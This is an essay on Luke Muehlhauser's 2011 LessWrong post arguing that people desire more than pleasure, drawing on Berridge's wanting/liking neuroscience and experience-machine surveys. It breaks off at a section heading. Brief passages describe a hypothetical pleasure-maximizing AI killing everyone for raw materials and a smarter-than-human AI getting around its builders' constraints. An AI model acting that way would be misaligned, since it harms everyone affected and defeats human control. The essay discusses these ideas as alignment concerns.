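# "Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone": Luke Muehlhauser's argument from wanting and liking

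## What the 2011 post argues

*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* is a short essay that Luke Muehlhauser posted on 11 June 2011 on LessWrong, a community website about rationality and artificial intelligence. He argues that people desire more than pleasure, so programming a superintelligent AI to maximize pleasure would not be enough to make it good for humanity. He supports this with a thought experiment about a machine that supplies endless pleasure, and then with brain research, much of it by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, that separates wanting a reward from liking it.

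Muehlhauser was a newcomer when he wrote the post. *Luke Muehlhauser*, Nikola Danaylov's 2012 write-up of an interview, describes a pastor's son from northern Minnesota who had left evangelical Christianity for atheism and science and had no university degree. He ran a podcast interviewing philosophers and scientists, and he wrote heavily footnoted posts for LessWrong. In April 2011 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and joined the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit focused on smarter-than-human AI and since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He started there as an unpaid visiting fellow, as he recounts in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. The institute hired him as a researcher at the end of the summer and made him executive director soon afterwards, so he was most likely still a visiting fellow when the post appeared in June.

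He wrote the essay with two groups in mind: people who told him that every human action springs from the desire for pleasure, and people who told him that programmers could solve the "Friendly AI problem" by having a superintelligence maximize pleasure. Friendly AI was LessWrong's term for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity, and the problem is to specify those goals. In an interview that MIRI (2011) published that September, Muehlhauser said that everyone has some idea of a good world, but a programmer has to be very precise about it because an AI will do exactly what its program specifies. "Maximize pleasure" is short and sounds kind, but Muehlhauser thought that a powerful machine with that goal might kill everyone for the raw materials and fill the solar system with tiny digital minds, each repeating the single most pleasurable experience possible.

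The two opinions draw on two doctrines that are easily confused. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the absence of pain. Value hedonism is the claim that only pleasure is good in itself, whatever people desire. The philosopher Alan Goldman (2016), in *Pleasure (and Happiness and Good Lives)*, lists them as separate theses that hedonists have held, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the other. For example, a value hedonist who rejects psychological hedonism might think that people do chase fame for its own sake, and that they are foolish to do so because fame is worth nothing beyond the enjoyment it brings. Anyone who says that all action aims at pleasure is a psychological hedonist. Anyone who wants an AI to maximize pleasure could be relying on either doctrine, and Muehlhauser does not ask which.

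### Pills, wires and machines

Muehlhauser's title echoes an older essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, begins with a conversation in which he and the futurist Greg Stock surprised each other. Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real joy. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he would not choose to take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun than doing science that the real thing could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, and said that he would therefore make sure never to take them.

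Yudkowsky concludes from the exchange that although people tend to do things that make them happy, happiness need not be their only reason for doing them. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing a blog post, one consequence is that his head stops hurting, which he values both for its own sake and because it lets him keep writing. Reducing all value to happiness would require showing that happiness is the only consequence that ever counts, which he thinks is hard to do. He also concedes that he would not value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. His intuition is that full value requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it, and the pill supplies only the enjoyment.

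Yudkowsky offers no data for any of this, and he hardly needs any, because he is mostly reporting his own values and where he wants to steer the future. He asks whether people *should* care about the things that make them happy, apart from the happiness itself. Muehlhauser adopted the conclusion and much of the title, but argued for a claim about what people *do* desire, which experiments might test.

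Stock's pills resemble a mild form of wireheading, which means stimulating a reward system directly instead of obtaining what it normally responds to. The image comes from an experiment James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current through a wire into its own brain. Bill Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, applies the idea to AI systems that act to raise the reward they observe. Scott Alexander (2010) had already connected wireheading to the neuroscience on LessWrong in *Are wireheads happy?*, where he asked whether people and animals with such wires in their heads enjoy the stimulation. They get upset when someone takes the current away, and will do anything to get it back. This is evidence that they want the current, but Alexander pointed out that neuroscientists had begun to separate wanting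 from liking. Muehlhauser listed Alexander's post among the related reading at the top of his own.

Muehlhauser's thought experiment goes back to the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would supply any experiences a person liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected people to decline to plug in for life, and he took this as a sign that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

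Muehlhauser's variant, the pleasure machine, is deliberately cruder. In it, a team of neuroscientists and computer scientists could connect your brain to a device that produced "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure", and you would live abnormally long to enjoy it. The team would then "blast you and the pleasure machine into deep space" at close to the speed of light, so that nobody could interfere. Muehlhauser asks, "Would you let them do this for you?"

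The long life removes the worry that the user would be trading years for intensity, and the launch removes the worry that someone might later switch the machine off. But the launch also makes the isolation vivid, and a person might refuse for that reason alone. Nozick's device offers a lifetime of chosen experiences, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while Muehlhauser's offers one feeling at full strength. This makes people more likely to refuse and their refusal less informative. Someone who cared about nothing outside her own mind but liked variety could turn down the pleasure machine and still accept Nozick's.

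Muehlhauser reports that most people say no, though he cites no survey and seems to be drawing on his own conversations. He says they then begin to notice that, besides pleasure, they want to visit Costa Rica, have good sex, and help the people they love succeed. The last example supports his argument best. People might want a trip or sex only for the pleasure, but a parent who wants her son to do well usually wants him actually to do well, even in the years when she won't be there to hear about it.

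### From intuition to the brain

Yudkowsky more or less stopped at this verdict, but Muehlhauser goes on because he doesn't fully trust it. He writes that people can be mistaken when they infer their desires from intuitions of this kind. A psychological hedonist could use that admission to argue that people who refuse the machine may simply be failing to imagine it, or may be misreporting their own motives, while pleasure still drives everything they do. More thought experiments would not change that hedonist's mind, so Muehlhauser looks for evidence about desire that does not depend on what people say about themselves.

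Muehlhauser had already covered the neuroscience in two posts that spring. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, posted on 27 March 2011, divides the brain's reward system into liking, wanting and learning. He presented it as a contribution to scientific self-help and promised a later post on what the research might mean for Friendly AI. The sequel of 9 April, *The Neuroscience of Desire*, already presents, as advice, the thesis that the June essay applies to AI. He tells his readers that wanting differs from liking and that people do not want only happiness or pleasure, so even a perfect hedonist might end up unsatisfied and would do well to attend to his other desires.

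"Liking" and "wanting" are technical terms here, with narrower meanings than the ordinary English words. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to a reward. Researchers measure it in animals and infants by movements of the face and mouth, such as the rhythmic licking of the lips that follows a taste of sugar. "Wanting", which Berridge also calls incentive salience, is the pull of a reward, or a cue for the reward, on attention and action. Dopamine largely drives it. Both "liking" and "wanting" can occur unconsciously. Neither term covers cognitive desires, which have a goal that the person can state and are what people ordinarily mean when they say that they want to see Costa Rica.

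In March Muehlhauser carefully divided wanting into the processes of incentive salience, "that may or may not be conscious", and conscious desires. He likewise divided liking into neural processes and the conscious experience of pleasure. In April he set out to study desire in another sense, as a cause of decisions under uncertainty, and reported evidence that the brain compares different goods on a common scale of subjective value. By June he had mostly dropped these distinctions. He wrote of objective measures of "wanting and liking (desire and pleasure)", equating wanting with desire and liking with pleasure.

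His main factual claim in June is that the brain's pathways for "wanting" and "liking" are separate but overlap a good deal. He thinks the overlap explains why people usually enjoy getting what they wanted, and so why they are tempted to believe that enjoyment was all they were after. He thinks the separation explains why getting what one wanted is sometimes disappointing, and why people would turn down the pleasure machine. He supports the claim with experiments in which a change in dopamine alters how hard an animal works for a reward, or how much a person craves a drug, without changing the pleasure. The support comes largely from one research program, with Berridge an author of 18 of the 30 works in the reference list.

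### The argument, and a missing premise

Set out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Most people, if someone offered them a lifetime in the pleasure machine, would refuse.
2. In the brain, "wanting" and "liking" are separate processes, which usually occur together.
3. So people desire more than pleasure.
4. So programming an AI to maximize pleasure does not solve the Friendly AI problem.

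Muehlhauser gives more weight to the brain research than to the refusals. He concludes that neuroscience "has confirmed what intuition could only suggest", namely that people desire more than pleasure. If that research turned out to concern something other than desire in the everyday sense, he would be left with the refusals, which he treats as only suggestive.

Muehlhauser's conclusion about AI is only that maximizing pleasure is not enough, and he doesn't say what would be. When a reader worried that people would move on to the next simple formula and tell the AI to maximize the neural signs of wanting, he cheerfully replied that he would then write a separate post about that. He thought it useful to show concretely how particular proposals fail.

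Even so, the last step does not follow as it stands, because line 3 is about what people desire and line 4 is about what an AI ought to do. Line 4 follows if we add the premise that an AI should promote what people desire, but Muehlhauser never states that premise. Without it, a value hedonist can accept everything down to line 3, including the rat experiments, and still want an AI to maximize pleasure, because they think the other things people desire are not worth having for their own sake.

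How much the omission matters depends on the opponent. Someone might argue that an AI should maximize pleasure because it should give people whatever they ultimately want, and all they ultimately want is pleasure. That person has already granted the missing premise, so Muehlhauser can use it against them. An early reader of the post took this argument to be its target, agreed that Muehlhauser had refuted it, and asked who actually held such a view.

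Muehlhauser almost certainly accepted the premise himself. In the September interview with MIRI he said, "We need advanced AI to want the same things we want." His reason was safety, since an AI that wanted something else would be far cleverer than its builders and would eventually get around any constraint they put on it. That is a good motive for people who want their desires fulfilled to build a machine that shares them, but it gives the value hedonist no reason to think that fulfilling desires is what matters.

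Later in the same interview he qualified the premise. He said he wants to eat salty foods all day but rather wishes he didn't, and he certainly would not want an AI to feed them to him all day. His desires might also change if he learned more. So an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and were more rational and more morally developed, rather than copy the desires they have now. Philosophers call these desires a person's ideal preferences; Muehlhauser preferred to speak of "value extrapolation".

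The amended premise is more plausible, but it makes the June argument harder to complete. The refusals and the dopamine experiments both concern people (and rats) as they are. To draw a conclusion about AI from ideal preferences, Muehlhauser would also have to show that people would still want more than pleasure if they were better informed and had thought it through. He may well be right that they would, but a hedonist can reply that a better-informed person would stop caring about Costa Rica.

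## How the brain separates wanting from liking

Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan had spent more than two decades collecting the kind of evidence Muehlhauser was looking for, mostly from rats. Such research is difficult because a rat's effort does not show whether it enjoys the reward. A rat that runs to a bowl of sugar water and empties it may love the taste, but a rat that felt driven to drink without enjoying it would do the same.

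### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

Berridge and his colleagues avoided this problem by using a test in which the rat doesn't have to work for the food. They run a fine tube into the rat's mouth, squirt in a flavoured liquid and watch the reaction. If the liquid is sweet, the rat licks its lips, pushes its tongue out sideways and licks its paws. If it is bitter, the rat gapes and shakes its head. Human infants, monkeys and apes make similar faces. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) compares the method to the way parents judge whether a baby enjoys the family's food.

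The reactions depend on the animal's needs as well as on the food. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* notes that sugar makes hungry rats lick their lips more than full ones, and that rats short of salt lick their lips at a brine that normally makes them gape. People who are hungry or short of salt report matching changes in how pleasant these tastes are. This is the best reason to treat the licking as a sign of pleasure rather than a fixed reflex to sweetness.

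A rat's licking is still not proof that the rat feels anything. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that the best evidence for one is what a person says. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, replies that nobody can be certain about other people's feelings either, and that affective reactions can occur without any feeling. He cites an experiment in which thirsty volunteers saw happy, neutral or angry faces, flashed too briefly for them to notice. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after neutral ones, and less after angry faces, but their ratings of their own mood did not change. But if "liking" can occur without feeling, then a rat's licking is only indirect evidence of felt pleasure, which is the kind that matters to a hedonist.

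Researchers use this measure to look for the places in the brain that produce "liking". They inject a tiny amount of an opioid drug at one site after another and count the licks that follow a sweet taste. The few sites where the count goes up are the hedonic hotspots, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. One lies in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and another in the ventral pallidum, to which the accumbens sends its signals. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, a review of possible surgical targets, reports that damage to the pallidal hotspot makes a rat react to sugar with disgust.

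The hotspots seem to depend on one another. Stimulating one recruits others, and blocking opioid signals in one can cancel a boost in "liking" that began in another. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) describes the systems behind "liking" as small and fragile, and the systems behind "wanting", which include the dopamine pathways, as large and robust. If this is right, intense wanting can arise easily, whereas intense pleasure needs several small regions to act together.

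### Taking dopamine away, and adding more

When he began his research, Berridge believed that dopamine was the brain's pleasure chemical. The idea came mainly from Roy Wise's anhedonia hypothesis, which held that animals on dopamine-blocking drugs stop working for rewards because food, sex and drugs no longer please them. The hypothesis also seemed to explain why rats without any dopamine ignore food under their noses and starve unless fed by tube, although they can still walk, chew and swallow.

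So Berridge expected dopamine blockers to suppress the licking reaction to sugar. They didn't, and neither did destroying the dopamine neurons. Berridge and Robinson (1998) reported the fullest test in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*. They used the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine to remove up to 99% of the dopamine from rats' nucleus accumbens and the neighboring neostriatum. The rats still licked their lips at sugar and gaped at bitter quinine as normal rats do.

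Berridge and Robinson tested whether the reactions could still change, to see if they reflected pleasure or only a crude reflex that had survived the operation. After the rats learned to associate a sweet taste with illness, they gaped at it. When given diazepam (Valium), which makes food more palatable to normal rats without acting through dopamine, they licked more. Yet they would not cross the cage to eat. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" a reward but not for "liking" it. Wise had by then retracted his claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure.

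Extra dopamine, by contrast, increases wanting without increasing liking. In *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) studied mice with a mutation that leaves only 10% of the normal amount of dopamine transporter, the protein that clears dopamine away after its release. These mice have about 70% more dopamine outside their cells. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they worked harder than normal mice and resisted distractions better, but they showed no more "liking" when they tasted sugar. A lifelong mutation may change a brain in many ways, but Berridge's group found the same pattern when they stimulated the dopamine system of ordinary rats.

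The evidence from humans is thinner, but people can describe what they feel. Muehlhauser cites an experiment that Marco Leyton and colleagues published in 2005. They gave cocaine users a diet low in the raw materials the body uses to make dopamine. The users then craved cocaine less, but the drug gave them as much euphoria as before. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons, also give normal ratings to the taste of sugar and chocolate milk, even when they have become apathetic about such things.

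Robinson and Berridge recount an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. Marian Fischman let cocaine users choose between two buttons, one delivering a very weak dose of cocaine and the other delivering salt water. The users could not feel the dose, and they said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge take this as "wanting" without conscious pleasure or conscious desire, so the example is rather awkward for anyone who equates "wanting" with desire in the everyday sense.

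Robinson and Berridge applied this distinction to addiction in a theory they first published in 1993. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-react to drug cues, and the change can last for years. "Wanting" grows while "liking" stays level or falls. The theory explains why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and why some crave a drug they no longer expect to enjoy.

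### A cue for something disgusting

A psychological hedonist can accept everything so far and still argue that "wanting" comes from past pleasure. On this view, an addict craves cocaine because it used to feel good, and a mouse runs for sugar because sugar has always tasted sweet. In reply, Muehlhauser cited an experiment by Amy Tindell and colleagues (2009) that tested whether an animal can want something it has only ever disliked.

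*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which rats learned that one tone came before a squirt of sugar solution and another before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, which they found disgusting. A third tone was followed by nothing. Electrodes recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, and only the sugar tone made them fire strongly. The experimenters then injected drugs that drain sodium from the body and mimic the hormones of salt deficiency, a condition that laboratory rats almost never experience. The next day they played the tones again without giving the rats any solution. The neurons now fired at least as strongly for the salt tone as for the sugar tone, while their responses to the sugar tone and the third tone did not increase.

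In the decisive test, the rats got no salt, and they had tasted none since becoming depleted of it. Muehlhauser mistakenly writes that the researchers recorded the signs of wanting "while feeding rats intense doses of salt". The correction helps his argument, because if the rats had been drinking brine at the time, they could have discovered that it now tasted good, and their "wanting" might have followed from that.

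Neurons firing in the pallidum are a fairly indirect sign of wanting, and a later version of the experiment measured behaviour instead. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) replaced the tones with metal levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then depleted the rats' sodium overnight. The next day, the first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day, although pressing did nothing. The sugar lever attracted them as much as before, and they still ignored a lever that predicted nothing. Days later, once their sodium was back to normal,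 the salt lever had lost most of its attraction.

### Putting the body into the equation

The result is a problem for a standard model of learning. In that model the brain stores a value *V* for each cue, based on the rewards that have followed it, and revises *V* only when an outcome turns out better or worse than expected. A salt cue with a negative *V* should stay repellent until the rat tastes salt again and finds it pleasant. Zhang and colleagues leave the stored value alone and add a factor *κ* (kappa) for the present state of the body. In simplified form, the incentive salience *W* of a cue is one of the following:

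*W* = *V* × *κ*, when a change of state makes an existing attraction stronger or weaker

*W* = *V* + log *κ*, when a change of state can turn repulsion into attraction, or the reverse

If the body is in the same state as during training, *κ* is 1 and both formulas give *W* = *V*. An appetite raises *κ* above 1, and being full lowers it below 1. (In the complete model *κ* acts on the immediate reward, and the model then adds the value of later rewards, discounted for delay.)

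Suppose training has left the salt cue with a value of −1.3, as in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. Mild salt hunger might give *κ* = 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so *W* is −0.61 and the cue still repels the rat, but less strongly. Severe depletion might give *κ* = 5. The logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, so *W* rises to +0.31 and the rat approaches, although it has learned nothing new about salt. The sugar cue's *W* does not change, because each appetite has its own *κ*.

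Multiplication would give the wrong answer here, since −1.3 × 5 is −6.5 and a depleted rat would flee from the lever. Multiplying by a negative number would make the cue attractive, but it would also reverse the order of tastes, making the most disgusting brine the most delightful. Addition raises the values of all the tastes together and keeps their order. A later model of salt appetite, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), also draws on evidence that taste and bodily state combine by addition.

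The equation describes the jump more than it explains it. Zhang and colleagues chose *κ* = 5 for illustration and had no independent way to measure it. They also do not explain how a brain that has never been short of salt before can attach a high *κ* only to the salt cue.

### What the salt rats liked

The salt experiments are weaker evidence against hedonism than they first appear, because the salt-depleted rats also showed signs of "liking" the salt. When Robinson and Berridge let them taste the brine, they showed 40 times as many "liking" reactions as on any earlier day, and fewer than half as many signs of disgust. More than 80% of the rats had begun to lick their lips at the lever before any salt arrived. In a separate group of animals, combining the cue with salt depletion produced the largest increase in neural activity in the front part of the accumbens shell, which contains a hedonic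 hotspot.

So these rats wanted something that had never given them pleasure, but it was about to give them a good deal, and the cue itself may have been pleasant. The experiments show that "wanting" doesn't have to be built from *remembered* pleasure, but not that an animal can want something without any pleasure being involved. The dopamine experiments are better evidence for that.

The instant change may also be limited to certain kinds of reward or behaviour. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a LessWrong post, compares the salt result with an experiment in which rats could press a lever for sugar-water or pull a chain for food pellets. Thirsty rats favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar-water while thirsty. The others apparently had to learn that it quenched thirst, whereas the salt rats knew at once what their bodies needed.

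Dopamine's part in salt appetite is doubtful too. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recorded from dopamine neurons in six rats as they tasted salt. The neurons' activity fell below its resting level when the rats had enough sodium and rose sharply when the rats were depleted, as incentive-salience theory predicts. But when the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, depleted rats drank just as much salt. Earlier experimenters had destroyed dopamine terminals throughout the brain and also found salt appetite intact. Drinking from a bottle differs from approaching a lever, so dopamine might still make the cue attractive. Even so, Muehlhauser's unqualified claim that dopamine is necessary for wanting looks too strong.

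### Did the people with electrodes enjoy it?

Unlike Olds and Milner's rats, a few human patients could say what the current felt like. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleague Charles Moan described a young man known as patient B-19. They had implanted electrodes deep in his brain as part of a notorious attempt to change his homosexuality. He pressed a button to stimulate himself more than a thousand times in a three-hour session, and he protested when they took it away. Heath reported that the patient felt pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal.

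Berridge and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach later interpreted the same record differently. They noticed that the stimulation aroused the man sexually and made him want to press again, but never brought him to orgasm. They also noticed that he did not clearly exclaim at how good it felt. They suspect that the electrode produced "wanting" with little or no "liking".

In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a second case, a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, and she began stimulating herself all day. She neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. The stimulation also made her anxious. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back.

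Both patients seem to have felt some pleasure, but their urge to press far exceeded it. We can't tell how much pleasure they felt from two case histories based on their doctors' notes, especially since the doctors in one case hoped for a particular result. An electrode also stimulates everything near its tip, so it may well have produced "wanting" and "liking" together. Still, the woman begged her family to take the device away, so it is hard to describe her as simply enjoying herself.

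### Where the science stands

Robinson and Berridge write in their 2024 review that most neuroscientists who study emotion have given up the idea that dopamine causes pleasure. This was partly because of the discovery in the 2000s that dopamine neurons often respond more to a cue for a reward than to the reward itself, and partly because of human studies from the same decade in which suppressing dopamine reduced wanting but not liking. Robinson and Berridge are judging the success of their own theory, but they also name prominent researchers who still write as if the old view were true. For example, Nora Volkow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that weakened dopamine release makes people with addictions less sensitive to reward, so that a drug no longer gives them the euphoria it once did. George Koob has also linked a loss of dopamine function to a loss of pleasure.

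Some human experiments support these dissenters. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues had people listen to music after taking levodopa, which raises dopamine, risperidone, which blocks some dopamine receptors, or a placebo. Levodopa increased both the pleasure listeners reported and the money they would spend on the music, and risperidone reduced both. In 2023 Peter Manza, Volkow and colleagues found that volunteers felt a much stronger "high" when a stimulant raised their dopamine quickly, as an injection does, than when it did so slowly, as a pill does. A "high" may include excitement and craving as well as pleasure, so this result is ambiguous, and the music study is harder to dismiss. Perhaps dopamine affects the enjoyment of music because so much of that enjoyment lies in anticipating what comes next. If so, findings about the taste of sugar may not apply to more complicated human pleasures.

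In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), the Oxford neuroscientist Edmund Rolls offers a more general alternative. He defines motivation as the state of acting to obtain an anticipated reward, and emotion as the state that follows when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. He thinks the same genes and brain systems define the reward in both cases. In humans and other primates, the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, computes how good a thing is, and another region learns which actions will obtain it. Wanting normally follows this reward value. If someone eats a food until they are full, its value drops, and they make no effort to get more the next time it is offered. Rolls makes an exception for habits, which can continue after the reward has lost its value. Many of Berridge's experiments also rely on Pavlovian cues, which trigger a response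 directly. Rolls considers this kind of conditioning a poor model of human emotion.

In a 2009 review of food reward, Berridge wrote that reward in the full sense requires both wanting and liking. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a cycle in which wanting dominates while a person pursues something and liking dominates while they consume it. To separate the two clearly, researchers have mostly had to use toxins, mutations or drugs, or to study people whose brains have been changed by illness or addiction.

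## Does the separation show that people value more than pleasure?

Muehlhauser's first premise is that most people would refuse a lifetime in the pleasure machine. Philosophers have since surveyed several hundred people about Nozick's experience machine to find out how many refuse it, and whether they refuse because they care about living in contact with reality, as Nozick thought.

### Why people refuse the machine

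Dan Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). Their reasons often had little to do with reality. Lorenzo Buscicchi notes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* that about a third of those who refused had ignored some condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had specified that everyone else could plug in too.

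Felipe De Brigard suspected that people mostly dislike leaving the life they already have. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In 2010 he asked students to imagine they had been living in an experience machine all along and could now unplug. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87% chose to stay in the machine when their life outside was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was as a millionaire in Monaco. In another version De Brigard told students only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% stayed.

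Only 24 students answered each version, and none of them answered Nozick's original, so we can't tell how much the reversal changed people's answers. The 13% who chose reality over the machine were choosing prison, a very unattractive option, and Buscicchi quotes the figure without mentioning this. As Rowland points out, De Brigard also reversed the status quo bias rather than removing it, because the machine is now the status quo. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine.

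If he is right, this weakens Nozick's argument more than Muehlhauser's. Nozick wanted to show that reality matters to people, whereas Muehlhauser needs only some motive besides pleasure, such as attachment to one's own familiar life. A hedonist would have to say that this attachment is just a habit, or a mistaken prediction of how pleasant the new life would be.

Weijers tried to eliminate status quo bias. He described a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and who had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must spend the rest of his life in one or the other. About 80 students said which would be best for him, and 55% chose the machine, roughly 40 percentage points more than would enter Nozick's machine themselves. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 of those points to a cleaner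 story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and only 12 to the status quo.

But Boris has much more fun in the machine, and someone could value reality and still think so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 online workers to choose. This time 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or assumed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

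Buscicchi objects that the respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. He adds that choosing reality meant giving up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. Rowland had anticipated the first objection by asking for explanations, and only one of the 73 respondents said that the choice made no difference. The second objection is harder to answer, because the survey is good evidence that people give reality some weight but can't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

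Ties to other people account for much of the resistance. When Weijers offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine, 42% thought they should accept. Among another 101, who were told that their family and friends had all gone into separate machines and would be out of reach either way, 68% thought so. This fits Muehlhauser's remark that people want to help those they love. It also fits hedonism, since staying in a world without one's family and friends would be much less pleasant.

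People's answers also depend on the kind of device. Buscicchi cites a 2018 study in which Hindriks and Douven found that 29% of participants would accept an experience machine, while 53% would accept an experience pill, which changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world. So some people who refuse the machine don't object to artificial pleasure itself, though almost half refused even the pill.

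A newer experiment uses ordinary objects and money instead of science fiction. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) had participants choose whether to give another participant, called Alex, an item with original notes in it or one with fake notes plus up to $50. In some cases Alex would never know which he had. Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, reports that 42% treated Alex's welfare as independent of what he believed, 29% cared about both, and 22% thought that only his beliefs counted, which is the view a hedonist would expect nearly everyone to take.

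Psychological hedonism is a claim about everyone, so Muehlhauser doesn't strictly need a majority to reject the machine. Three of De Brigard's 24 students chose real life even when it meant prison. But the philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes every desire people form, including the desire to stay out of the machine, and his argument would cover these students too. Perhaps people refuse to plug in because the thought upsets them, much as some avoid the dentist and suffer more later. Buscicchi finds this plausible as part of the explanation, but says that as a complete explanation it assumes the psychological hedonism that the refusals seem to contradict. Still, a survey cannot rule out a hidden motive, which is why Muehlhauser turned to evidence from the brain.

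### What a craving shows

Cognitive desires, as Berridge describes them, rest on memories of a goal and expectations about which actions will achieve it, and they depend less on dopamine than "wanting" does. "Wanting" comes in surges, usually when a cue appears. When experimenters kept dopamine high in a rat's nucleus accumbens for an hour, the rat's "wanting" for sugar still rose sharply at each cue and faded within a minute or so after the cue had gone. A mother's desire for her son to do well is not much like "wanting" of this kind.

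The two normally work together, with "wanting" adding urgency to a goal the person already has. Berridge describes a man whose doctors had just switched on an electrode in his nucleus accumbens. The man remarked that he was in Cologne and had never visited its cathedral, and he went the day after the operation. His wish looks a lot like Muehlhauser's example of wanting to see Costa Rica. The current may have created the wish or strengthened an interest he already had.

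Wanting can also increase without any increase in liking. At least 15% of Parkinson's patients who take certain newer drugs, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly, develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue a hobby. They do not seem to enjoy these things any more than before, and many find the urges disturbing. The compulsions typically weaken when doctors lower the dose.

An addict who takes a drug that he craves, but no longer enjoys or expects to enjoy, is not acting for pleasure. Cases like his are strong evidence against the claim that all human action springs from the desire for pleasure. But he may also think the drug worthless and pay for treatment to be rid of the craving, so his case doesn't show that he values anything besides pleasure. Muehlhauser's claim that people desire more than pleasure is about things like the success of the people they love, and we learn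 very little about those from an addict's craving.

A reader called Hul-Gil made a similar objection in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. Hul-Gil argued that the drug cases show only that people can be wrong about what will give them pleasure. On this account, dopamine normally signals pleasure, so a drug that raises it makes people pursue something they wrongly expect to enjoy. Another reader, Friendly-HI, replied with the example of a smoker who hates smoking but smokes anyway. Hul-Gil then withdrew the claim that people *desire* only pleasure and said instead that pleasure is the only thing they value for its own sake.

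The retreat was wise, because the word "fooled" does not fit the smoker. People who are mistaken about what they will enjoy usually stop once they find out, as Hul-Gil did with wanting several chocolate bars at a time, but the smoker has found out and keeps smoking. Hul-Gil's own history also raises a difficulty for the revised claim, because during a past problem with opioids, Hul-Gil felt pleasure as pure as any and still wanted to talk to people, write and draw.

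Hul-Gil had a better case about salt, writing that once we know about it, we will want it for the pleasure. This fits the salt-depleted rats, which were attracted to the cue for salt shortly before they would like the salt itself.

Berridge thinks a cognitive desire could not have produced the rats' sudden leap, because such a desire depends on a thing's learned value and would not have changed until the rats tasted the salt again. People who are short of salt for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill without craving any, until they come across salt or something that reminds them of it. If he is right, this further helps the hedonist, because the salt experiment shows that "wanting" can be independent of past pleasure, while the considered desires that matter most to Muehlhauser depend on learning from pleasure, at least where food is concerned.

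Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on LessWrong, distinguished four things that "desire" can mean. A person can feel an automatic urge to do something (wanting) or be disposed to do it after deliberating (planning). A person can also respond to an event with automatic pleasure (liking) or judge on reflection that it was good (approving). Nesov warned that these meanings are themselves unclear and do not settle what anyone should do, but they do show where Muehlhauser's evidence falls short. The dopamine experiments separate wanting from liking, while the people who refuse the machine are planning, and perhaps disapproving. Experiments on rats provide little evidence about planning or approval.

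### Does a thing please because people value it?

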